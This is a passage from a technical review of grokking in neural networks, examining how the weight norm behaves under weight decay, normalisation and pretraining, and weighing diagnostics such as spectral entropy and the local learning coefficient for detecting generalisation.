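Take n = 400 and d = 360, as in some of their experiments, and let θ start near zero. The nuisance weights adjust quickly and soon classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, while accuracy on new examples stays near 50%. But 360 weights cannot fit 400 random labels exactly, so about a tenth of the squared error remains. Without weight decay, this remaining error makes θ grow according to

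dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ).

Growth is slow if the feature is small or θ starts small. With ε = 0.01 and a starting θ of 0.01, the formula gives 95% test accuracy at about t = 3,100. In Gning and Dohmatob's simulations, the time to generalise agreed with their theory. The model thus generalises late without weight decay, slingshots or any special penalty.

The norm follows from their formulas by a short calculation. They assume that u and v start equal, and these weights then stay equal, so u² + v² = 2θ/ε. The nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ as the true feature takes over. With no decay, the total squared norm is about

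2θ/ε + 9.2(1 − θ)²,

where 9.2 is d/(n − d − 1), the average squared norm of the nuisance weights when θ = 0.

| θ | Test accuracy | Squared norm, ε = 0.1 | Squared norm, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 91% | 16.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 2 |

Switching from the nuisance features to the true feature more than doubles the squared norm when ε = 0.1 but cuts it by nearly four-fifths when ε = 1. The norms are equal at about ε = 0.22. A small feature requires large values of u and v, however well it predicts the answer. The values in the middle rows are calculated on the assumption that the nuisance weights keep pace with θ, which is accurate only for small ε. The first and last rows compare the two solutions and do not depend on that assumption.

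When the feature is small, weight decay makes the rule harder to learn. At ε = 0.01, the squared norm rises from 9.2 to 200 as θ goes from 0 to 1. A weight decay of 0.0001 stops θ at about 0.9 and delays 95% test accuracy from about t = 3,100 to 3,900. With weight decay above about 0.00017, the model never reaches 95%.

Without weight decay, late generalisation here depends on incomplete memorisation, as in Huang and colleagues' narrow network. If nuisance features outnumber examples, they can fit every label exactly. The error that changes θ then disappears before the model has learned the true feature, so test accuracy stays near chance. With cross-entropy, some error would remain in exact arithmetic, but rounding can remove it.

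### Does a delay require a falling norm?

Explanations that depend on a falling norm fail wherever a network generalises while its norm rises. Their defenders can reply that weight decay is only one of several pressures towards the rule that generalises, and *Omnigrok* allows for this by attributing the fall in norm to "implicit or explicit regularization". But this version still requires the norm to fall.

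Varma and colleagues' version is harder to refute because it compares the norms of two circuits at equal scores. In Prieto and colleagues' runs, the scores could grow along with the norm, so the rule may still have been the more efficient solution. The core-and-nuisance model is a clearer counterexample to the idea that a network must prefer the rule because it is efficient. With ε = 0.01, the rule needs over twenty times the squared norm of the nuisance fit. Training still finds the rule because the rule removes error that the nuisance weights cannot.

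Truong and colleagues claim only that the norm controls how long generalisation takes in networks where it sets the scale of the outputs. They expect it to matter less with normalisation, with penalties on other properties, or on tasks whose solution is not tied to one norm. The counterexamples are compatible with this claim, because a network can generalise while its norm rises and still do so later than it would have at a smaller norm. Networks trained with ⊥Grad generalise quickly, which suggests that this delay often occurs under cross-entropy.

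*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* makes the stronger claim that under weight decay a delay can occur only if the norm is higher at memorisation than after generalisation. Runs without weight decay cannot test this. Golechha's run had weight decay, but the added term overrode it. The core-and-nuisance model with ε = 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001 is a fairer test, because weight decay is its only penalty. It fits nearly all its training examples early and generalises thousands of time units later, while its squared norm rises from about 9 to about 180. The delay law assumes that training first reaches a memorising solution with a large norm, but here the memorising solution has the smaller norm. A delay therefore requires a higher norm at memorisation when weight decay has to remove the memorised material, but not when the network is slow to learn a weak feature.

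## Which norm to measure in layered, normalised and large networks

Two networks with several layers can give the same output for every input and still have very different parameter norms, so a change in the norm does not necessarily mean that the function the network computes has changed.

### One function with many norms

Take a network with a single hidden neuron, whose output is v × max(0, wx). This is a ReLU neuron, which turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying w by a positive number c makes the neuron's output c times as large, and dividing v by c cancels the change. All of these settings therefore compute the same function:

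| w | v | Output for x = 3 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 12 | 8.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4.12 |

The same rescaling is possible between any two neighbouring layers of a larger ReLU network. The total norm is smallest when the two layers have equal norms.

Weight decay moves the weights towards this balance. Under gradient flow, the loss gradient leaves w² − v² unchanged, because it moves w in proportion to v and v in proportion to w. Weight decay shrinks this difference as e^(−2λt). Suppose the weights start at (8, 0.5) and the loss gradient keeps their product at 4. The norm then falls from 8.02 to 3.43 at t = 1/λ and 2.84 at t = 2/λ, while the network's output stays the same for every input.

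### Parts that grow while the rest shrinks

The total norm can also fall while the norm of the part of the network that computes the solution grows. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) observed this on sparse parity in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. Each input was a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. It fitted the training data first and generalised suddenly much later.

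To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers removed as many as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. After generalisation, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. Three values have eight possible combinations, so the network may use one neuron for each combination. The researchers also constructed a version by hand that needs only six neurons.

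They then went back and compared the average norm of these few neurons with that of the remaining ones throughout training. The two averages were similar until shortly before generalisation, when the average for the few neurons began to grow rapidly and the average for the rest slowly decayed. The norms of the neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly at first and then shrank.

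The total can hide this. For example, if 1,000 neurons each have a norm of 1, their total norm is 31.6. If six of them grow to 8 and the other 994 shrink to 0.1, the total falls by 37% to 19.8, although every neuron that the network now relies on is eight times as large as before.

Merrill and colleagues believe the growing norms of the few neurons cause the switch to the generalising solution, but they did not test this by changing those norms directly. Like restricted loss, their measure requires a finished network.

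### What LayerNorm does to the norm

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) takes the previous layer's outputs, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1). Multiplying all the previous layer's weights by ten therefore doesn't change the network's output, and a layer with this property is called scale-invariant.

After this step, LayerNorm usually multiplies each number by a trainable weight called a gain. The next layer's weights can then be rescaled too, because multiplying them by c and dividing the gains by c leaves the function unchanged. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* for RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

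Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which LayerNorm then normalises. This cancels a change of scale only if it applies equally to every contribution, so scaling up one layer increases that layer's share of the total.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm on modular addition and varied the share of the addition table used for training. The total norm at generalisation had a standard deviation of 15% to 17% of its mean, while the norm of the unembedding, the last weight matrix, varied by only 3% to 5%. The unembedding norm also varied by only about 4% across a tenfold range of learning rates. The unembedding turns the output of the final LayerNorm into scores, so its scale directly affects how confident the network is. Weights before a LayerNorm can change in size with much less effect.

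However, when Truong and colleagues held the unembedding norm above its usual value, generalisation took at most about twice as long, and holding an earlier group of weights had a similar effect. They then removed LayerNorm and held the total norm instead, which had a far larger effect:

| Held norm, relative to the critical norm | Held norm | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 31.4 | 718 |
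| 1.00 | 36.9 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 42.4 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 44.3 | 99,920 |

Raising the held norm by 35%, from 31.4 to 42.4, made generalisation take about a hundred times as long.

Holding the unembedding norm fixed had a surprisingly weak effect, given that a high norm slows generalisation mainly by enlarging the scores, and the unembedding helps to set their size. The gains in the final LayerNorm may have changed to compensate. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers held one group of weights at a time in networks with LayerNorm but all the weights together in networks without it. They do not rule out that several norms jointly control the timing of generalisation in networks with LayerNorm.

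### The effective learning rate

The output of a scale-invariant layer depends only on the direction of its weights, but their norm still affects training because a step of a given length turns the weights less when their norm is larger. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the weights turns them by 5.7 degrees if their norm is 1 and by 0.57 degrees if it is 10.

The effective learning rate measures the size of a step relative to the weights. Under Adam, where step length depends little on gradient size, it is η/‖θ‖. Under plain gradient descent it is η/‖θ‖², because doubling the weights of a scale-invariant layer also halves the gradient. Doubling the norm therefore halves the effective learning rate under Adam and quarters it under gradient descent.

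In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the norm itself or this ratio determines when a network generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117, for up to a million steps. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, first letting the norm change freely and then periodically rescaling the weights to their starting norm.

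When the norm was free to change, the networks generalised reliably only under strong weight decay, and the learning rate had a larger effect than the weight decay. They generalised quickly and reliably when the norm was held near its starting value. Lyle and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on the effective learning rate rather than the norm on its own. A network has to take steps that are large enough, relative to its weights, to change its features. Weight decay increases the relative step size by shrinking the weights, but a higher learning rate can also increase it.

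The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Holding the norm near its starting value stops it from climbing during memorisation. In a network without LayerNorm, this keeps the steps large relative to the weights but also limits the size of the scores.

With LayerNorm added, however, networks with a held norm failed to generalise, even at a high effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues explain that LayerNorm feeds much larger numbers into the attention stage, which makes attention too narrowly focused and harder to train. A network can compensate by shrinking the weights that compute attention, but only if its norm is free to change. The held networks generalised once the researchers applied weight decay to LayerNorm's gains. Large relative steps are therefore not enough for generalisation, since they can also lead from one poor solution to another.

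With this fix, the researchers could trigger generalisation when they wanted. They first trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for generalisation. Raising the rate to 0.01 then changed the features and made the networks generalise, while raising it to 0.001 did neither.

Truong and colleagues disagree that the effective learning rate is the main factor. In their clamp experiment on a network without LayerNorm, raising the norm by about 50% changed the time to generalise far more than raising the learning rate eightfold. If only the ratio η/‖θ‖ mattered, the learning rate should have had the larger effect. Their result makes sense if a larger norm in such a network both makes each step turn the weights less and makes the network too confident in its training answers. In a scale-invariant layer, a larger norm has only the first effect.

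The first effect also appears in image recognition. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on part of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70, and raised the learning rate again when they added the new images. In the second stage, features changed noticeably less in networks whose norm had grown freely than in those whose norm was held constant, although the updates were similar in size. The networks with a constant norm reached the same final accuracy whether they started with 10%, 50% or all of the images.

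### What sets the norm in a language model

Language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. Their main training stage, pretraining, usually goes through a very large collection of text about once. New text keeps the gradients noisy, and noisy steps increase the weight norm even if they have no consistent direction.

A simple model shows where this growth stops. Suppose each step changes every weight by about η in a random direction. The average squared weight then grows by η² per step, so without weight decay the norm grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Weight decay removes about 2ηλ times the average squared weight. The two effects balance when the typical size of a weight is

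√(η/(2λ)).

*Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) cites earlier work for this balance and for the observation that, under weight decay, the optimiser rather than the data determines the scale of a weight. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) uses a similar model and finds the balance point informative, although it cautions that the model does not accurately predict norms in real training, because it assumes that steps are at right angles to the weights and that successive gradients are unrelated.

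By this formula, a norm can rise and fall without any memorisation. With a learning rate of 0.00045 and a weight decay of 0.1, the typical weight settles at 0.047. If the learning rate then drops to a tenth, as it commonly does by the end of pretraining, that value falls to 0.015. Weights that start at 0.02 would first grow and later begin to shrink just because the learning rate changed.

These are the settings of Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) without using any document twice. They tracked the norm of each type of weight matrix separately:

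| Weights | Norm during training |
|---|---|
| Query and key matrices (decide where attention goes) | Grows, then levels off at 120–180 billion tokens |
| Value matrices (decide what attention passes on) | Grows throughout, but more and more slowly |
| Input embedding (no weight decay) | Levels off at about 250 billion tokens |
| Unembedding | Peaks near 100 billion tokens, then declines |

The query and key matrices match the simple model most closely, because this network normalises their outputs without a gain, which makes the matrices scale-invariant. Their norms levelled off after roughly 26,000 to 39,000 steps. This timing is plausible, because at the highest learning rate the squared norm would move most of the way to its balance point in about 11,000 steps. Late in training, the same adjustment would take over 100,000 steps, longer than the entire run, which may be why these norms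 did not fall with the learning rate.

The unembedding norm rose and then fell. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the fall to weight decay, while a separate penalty kept the size of the scores steady. A move from memorising to generalising does not explain the rise and fall. The loss on held-out text fell at every checkpoint they list, from 2.70 at 100 billion tokens to 2.58 at the end, when the training loss was 2.60. After the early stages, the two losses were never far apart.

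Norms do not always level off. Merrill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the norm of Google's T5 language model grew throughout training. Strong weight decay can instead make the weights so small that training becomes unstable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that stronger decay made loss spikes more frequent with five kinds of normalisation.

### What the norm does in pretraining

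In pretraining, the norm affects the loss mainly through the effective learning rate, which is the ratio of learning rate to norm. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 124 million weights using four very different learning-rate schedules. At every step they set the norms of the weight matrices so that this ratio was the same in all four runs. The loss curves differed by about 0.002 to 0.003 on average, less than the difference from changing the random starting weights (0.011) or the order of the data (0.016). In 26 such comparisons, on models with up to a billion weights, the average difference was always below 0.005.

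They also tested weight decay without prescribing the norm. When they removed the decay, the norm grew steadily and the loss followed a different curve. They then changed only the learning rate, so that its ratio to the norm was the same as in the run with weight decay. The two loss curves came within 0.005 of each other on average, even though the norms differed.

In another experiment, making the norm grow faster late in training led to a lower final loss than ordinary weight decay. The growing norm reduced the effective learning rate, which helped the model converge.

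This finding is about loss, and Liu and colleagues warn that models with matching loss curves may still differ in weights, features or abilities. The finding also doesn't follow from scale invariance alone. When they fixed the gains, which should make a transformer more scale-invariant, the loss curves matched less closely, and they do not know why.

Wen and colleagues went further with Hyperball, a method that holds each attention and feed-forward matrix at its starting norm and makes the size of every step a set fraction of that norm. They combined it with the Muon optimiser on models with up to 1.2 billion weights. At the largest size, AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more text to match the loss of this combination, and about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. The norms of these matrices therefore do not need to rise or fall for a language model to learn well, although the embeddings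 and gains could still change in size.

Weight decay seems to matter more when training repeats the same text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary language models with a billion weights, with and without weight decay. Removing the decay raised the norm in every case. On 96 billion tokens of fresh text, the models learned faster without it. On one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing it made the loss on new text much worse. This is consistent with weight decay limiting memorisation, but removing the decay also changes the effective learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the norm. Even without weight decay, repetition had little effect on diffusion language models, which fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one.

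Weight decay can also help in more ordinary conditions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models trained on 20 tokens per weight had the lowest loss on new text when weight decay was stronger than the usual default of 0.1. The best strength was lower for models trained on more text.

A lower norm does not reliably indicate a better language model. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) reports that Adam could reach a lower norm but a higher loss on new text in two small models trained on limited data. The link between norm and performance was clearer in the study's smaller, non-language tasks.

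### Has the rise and fall appeared outside small datasets?

In the full pattern, the norm rises during memorisation and falls before or during a late jump in generalisation. This pattern has so far appeared only in networks trained many times over on small datasets. No published study has shown it in ordinary language-model pretraining.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* gives the closest example with real text. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to tell positive from negative film reviews, using about 21,000 from IMDB. They multiplied the starting weights by ten and used a weight decay of only 0.01. The norm fell at first, rose as the network memorised the reviews, then fell again under weight decay. The network had memorised the reviews by about step 20,000, but test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, when it jumped to over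 80%.

By then, the network had gone through the same reviews more than 2,000 times. The enlarged starting weights may also have contributed to the delay. The researchers say that grokking is not common in large language models. The network was based on BERT, a transformer with LayerNorm, so the curve also includes weights whose scale has little effect on the output.

Two studies report delayed generalisation during pretraining, but neither tracked the norm. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers counted a training passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. Performance on related test questions improved only later, with a different delay for each group of passages, so there was no single moment when the whole model began to generalise. Over the same period, the model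 increasingly used the same parts of its network to process different passages.

This delay differs from the one on modular addition in several ways. OLMoE was trained on most passages only about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work would count a low loss on text not yet used in training as generalisation. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which makes a sharp rise in each group's accuracy likely whatever the cause. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues measured test performance after a further round of training, so pretraining alone may not explain the delay.

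Muckatira and colleagues looked for a delay between memorising and generalising in grammar instead. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to incorrect ones with "this sketches". They split the examples by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. The model with 60 million weights typically took 100 to 900 more steps to reach 80% accuracy on unseen phrases than on seen ones.

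This comparison covers five grammatical patterns, after the researchers dropped a sixth that showed no delay. Random splits of the same size did not produce similar delays, so group size does not explain the delays. But phrases that occur in the training text may contain more common words, which could make them easier to learn. The training loss was still falling when the delay occurred, so the models had not finished fitting their training data.

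## What a norm curve can tell about the solution a network has found

With labelled test data, we can check directly whether a network generalises. The parameter norm would be a useful diagnostic if it let us check without test data, or earlier. For that, it would have to differ, or at least change differently, between networks that have memorised and networks that have learned a rule. It doesn't always do so even in the two-weight model, where (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same norm and fit the training example equally well but give different outputs on new inputs.

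### Similar norms, different solutions

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) found a similar problem in networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers trained on MNIST digits. The starting weights were eight times the usual size, and the weight decay was 0.01. At each depth, they compared two networks trained on different numbers of images. The two norm curves fell smoothly and largely overlapped, although the test accuracy curves differed. With 5,000 images, the 12-layer network generalised in one late rise. With 7,000 images, its test accuracy rose twice, first alongside training accuracy and then after training accuracy had reached its maximum.

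The large starting weights probably explain the overlap. If most of the norm is left over from the random initialisation, weight decay shrinks it in much the same way whatever the network is learning.

Fan and colleagues suggest feature rank as a better indicator. It counts the directions in which a layer's outputs vary noticeably from input to input, and it differed clearly between the two networks. When a network generalised in one late rise, the rank began to fall as test accuracy started to climb. But the rank went up during the first of the two rises on 7,000 images, so test accuracy can improve without the rank falling.

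Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks that started with equal norms. They first trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised. They then deleted the 60% of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. The pruned network's test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as the original network's training accuracy. As a control, they trained a full network with its starting weights scaled down to match the pruned network's norm, and it generalised much later.

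All these networks ended with similar norms, but the sums of their absolute weights differed. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a norm of 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.41. When two networks have the same norm, the one with the smaller sum has most of its weight in fewer connections.

The control rules out a small starting norm as the reason for the faster generalisation. Deleting weights was not enough either, because established pruning methods that did not use the finished network gave no speed-up. The speed-up depended on which weights were kept, and these were chosen using a network that had already learned the rule. The norm could still affect the delay in networks that have to learn the rule from scratch.

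In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took networks that had memorised and trained only which weights to switch off, without changing the values of the rest. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs. The memorising networks therefore already contained most of what a much better solution needed, but this could not be seen from their norm. Switching off weights reduces the norm of those that remain in use, so the experiment did not compare networks of equal norm.

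Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, matched the norm throughout training rather than only at the start. They were studying spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a layer's outputs spread over the available directions:

H = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ)/ln d.

Here d is the number of outputs, and pₖ is the share of their variation that lies along the k-th principal direction. H is 1 if the outputs vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary along only one.

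In ten runs of one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, the entropy of the last layer before the scores fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 at generalisation. With d = 128, these values correspond to an even spread over about 44 and about 19 directions, respectively. The norm rose and then levelled off, and some saved copies of the networks had nearly identical norms but very different test accuracy.

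To keep the entropy high, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's representation into each example's own at every training step. In a control group, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in ordinary runs. The ordinary runs generalised after 14,360 steps on average. In the control group, 28 of 30 runs generalised, after 22,664 steps on average.

So networks with matching norm curves can generalise at very different times. The experiment is weaker evidence for the researchers' other conclusion, that falling entropy is the main cause of generalisation. Mixing also makes the task harder, because the network must produce the right answer from a representation that partly belongs to another example. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may also have affected the gradients and AdamW's running averages.

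### A rising norm before and after a collapse

The norm can move in the same direction whether a network is getting better or worse. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps, or about two million passes through the data. They used squared error, no weight decay, and starting weights eight times the usual size.

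The network fitted its training data within 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then climbed to a peak at about one million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million. Training accuracy stayed perfect, and the norm rose throughout. The researchers call this late drop in test accuracy anti-grokking. It happened on the original training data, unlike the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced by switching to a smaller dataset. Softmax rounding cannot explain the drop, because the network trained on squared error.

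With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time. The norm decreased or levelled off in that run.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, by the same two researchers, extended this work. In one variation, they started the digit network with weights four times their usual size instead of eight. Its norm averaged 17.5 before generalisation, 16.8 while the network generalised well and 27.6 during the collapse. A sharp rise after a long flat stretch would have been a reason to check this network. Such a rise would have been harder to spot in the original run, because the norm had been rising all along.

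They also found that average test accuracy collapsed from 97% to 68% in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Guessing would give under 1% on this task and 10% on the digits, although the paper describes both collapses as a return to chance.

The total norm of the transformer's embedding is a poor indicator of whether the network has the rule. Three frequencies dominated the network's scores both before and after the collapse. They accounted for 28% of the embedding's squared norm before generalisation, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse. The waves in the scores remained after the collapse, and the strongest was about seven times as large as at peak accuracy. The network therefore seems to have kept the rule while other weights grew and overwhelmed its effect, although the paper calls this catastrophic forgetting.

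### Diagnosing a network from its weights alone

Prakash and Martin propose two measures that need neither training nor test data. Both come from WeightWatcher, a program Martin develops, and rest on a theory Martin helped create.

The first is an exponent, α. The program squares the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and fits a power law to the largest squared values. The number of squared values near x falls off roughly as x^(−α), so a small α means a few directions are far stronger than the rest. According to the theory, a layer generalises best at α = 2 and overfits below that. In the digit network without weight decay, the average α was 4.0 before generalisation, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse.

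The second measure counts "correlation traps". The program shuffles the entries of a weight matrix at random, which should leave the squared singular values within a predictable range. A value far above that range is a trap. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their sizes, so a single very large weight can cause a trap. After the collapse, the first layer of the digit network contained a weight of about −14.8 and had 7.5 traps on average. The transformer had none before the collapse and about five per layer after it.

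Prakash and Martin concluded from the digit network that α alone distinguishes all three phases, but this did not hold for the transformer. Its average α was 4.1 before generalisation, 2.0 at peak accuracy and 3.9 after the collapse, so α barely separates a network that has only memorised from one that has lost its ability to generalise. How much warning α gives is also unclear. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes it as an early warning, but also reports that it fell below 2 just after test accuracy dropped.

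Traps separated the phases better, but they also appeared in the digit network with weight decay, which kept most of its test accuracy. The two papers differ on when traps first appear. For the digit network without weight decay, the 2025 paper lists one trap in each of two layers at peak accuracy. The 2026 paper lists none, although the other entries in the table are the same in both papers. If the 2025 figures are right, traps appear before the collapse, but also while the network is generalising at its best.

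Other measures did not reveal the collapse. The share of inactive neurons, one of three measures Golechha proposed for tracking grokking, kept rising both while the network improved and while it deteriorated.

### Looking for the rule or for usable features

In Nanda and colleagues' run on modular addition, restricted and excluded loss changed well before test accuracy jumped. But calculating either one requires knowing the rule the finished network uses, so researchers cannot use them to predict the jump during a run.

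Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a measure called the Fourier fraction, which requires knowledge of the task but not of the finished network. For modular addition, it is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' outputs that depends only on the sum of the two inputs. Calculating it requires running the network on every pair of inputs.

In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer were trained on addition modulo 31. Apart from weight decay, the training method kept the length of each step fixed, however small the gradient. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 runs kept perfect training accuracy, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, test accuracy rose from zero to over 90%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

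The fraction's trend is easier to interpret than its level, because the fraction need not be close to 1 in a network that has learned the rule. In a related type of network, the solution with the largest margin has a fraction of only 0.4. The fraction can rise either because the useful variation grows or because the rest shrinks.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also tested whether the hidden features were already good enough for generalisation. At various points in training, they fitted a separate output layer to these features using only the training pairs, then tested it on the other pairs. This separate layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The network had useful features by then, but its own output layer was not yet using them well.

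This test requires test data but not a known rule. It does not always show in advance that test accuracy will rise. When Fan and colleagues fitted similar output layers to their deep networks, the accuracy of those layers rose at the same time as the networks' own test accuracy.

### Measuring how the outputs spread

Measuring spectral entropy requires only a sample of inputs, without their answers. In all ten runs on addition modulo 97, entropy fell markedly before the network generalised, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. On rearrangements of five objects, the same criterion was met before generalisation in only five of ten runs, perhaps because those networks generalised too quickly for the fall to register in time.

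Low entropy does not guarantee generalisation. Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers generalised, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its outputs had concentrated in a few directions that did not match the waves of the rule. The researchers suspect that attention makes these waves easier to learn. Attention cannot be essential, though, because Minegishi and colleagues' network generalised on modular addition without it.

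Entropy was a much better predictor than the norm of when a transformer would generalise. The gap between the current entropy and its average value at generalisation explained about half of the variation in the time left before generalisation, while the norm explained about 7%. Even so, the entropy-based predictions were typically off by about 3,000 steps. The study also reports an average error of 4.1%, but only for predictions made one step before generalisation.

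A change that precedes generalisation may not be necessary for it. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) found that a network's representations of examples with the same answer began to cluster before it generalised, but that other networks generalised without such clustering. It argues that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation under mild assumptions. Relative flatness measures how little the loss rises when the weights change, taking the size of the weights into account.

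### The local learning coefficient

Rescaling neighbouring layers can change ordinary measures of flatness, as well as the norm, without changing any of the network's outputs. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power of this coefficient. The coefficient is d/2 if the loss curves upwards in all d directions, and lower if the weights can move in some directions without raising the loss.

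In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the coefficient in two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53, whose hidden neurons squared their inputs. They estimated it from training data alone. Averaged over 100 random starts, the coefficient peaked before generalisation, fell as test accuracy rose, and kept falling for some time after accuracy had stopped improving. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until the network had generalised, then began to rise.

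Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one. Their formulas do not clearly predict a fall, so the evidence for it comes from the measurements. For the network in this experiment, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorising with fixed hidden features and about 81,000 for a typical generalising solution. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first leaves out the hidden-layer weights and the second would be lower if the network used only some of its neurons.

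The coefficient also depends on the size of the network. Its final value grew in proportion to the width, although networks of every width generalised. A single value is therefore hard to interpret without one from a similar network for comparison.

The learning coefficient also cannot always identify the right solution from training data. In the two-weight model, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip along the zero-loss line, with a width proportional to √ε. The coefficient is therefore ½ everywhere on the line, including at (1, 1), which adds correctly, and at (3, −1), which does not. These two solutions have different norms, so the norm can distinguish them even though the coefficient cannot.

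Estimating the coefficient also takes far more work than computing a norm. For a small network on addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used 500 samples from two independent chains of noisy training steps near the current weights. The researchers chose the chains' settings by searching a grid of 25 combinations.

### Reading the shape of a norm curve

The norm is still worth recording, because it costs almost nothing and narrows down what may be happening. But each of the common shapes has several explanations, and telling them apart takes another measurement:

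| Norm pattern | Possible explanations | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, then fall | Weight decay is removing memorised answers that a rule has replaced; it is removing unused weights or evening out the layers; it is erasing exceptions that the rule does not cover; the learning rate has dropped | Outputs on new inputs before and after the fall, which stay the same if only unused weights have gone; accuracy on known exceptions; a repeat run with a constant learning rate |
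| Steady rise | The network is growing more confident in the same answers; it is learning a rule with little or no weight decay; it is losing a rule that it had learned | Test accuracy over time, which does not change if only confidence grows; without test data, a count of correlation traps, as a reason to look further |
| Steady fall | Large starting weights are shrinking while the features stay the same; the weights are drifting towards the true rule; they are drifting away from it | A new output layer fitted to the hidden features at several points, to see whether the features have improved; test error, to see whether the drift helps |
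| Plateau | Rounding error has stopped training; the loss gradient and weight decay are in balance and the solution is no longer changing; the features are changing at a constant norm, as in the clamp experiments of Truong and colleagues | The size of the loss gradient, which is zero if rounding has stopped training; feature rank or spectral entropy at several points, to see whether the features are still changing |
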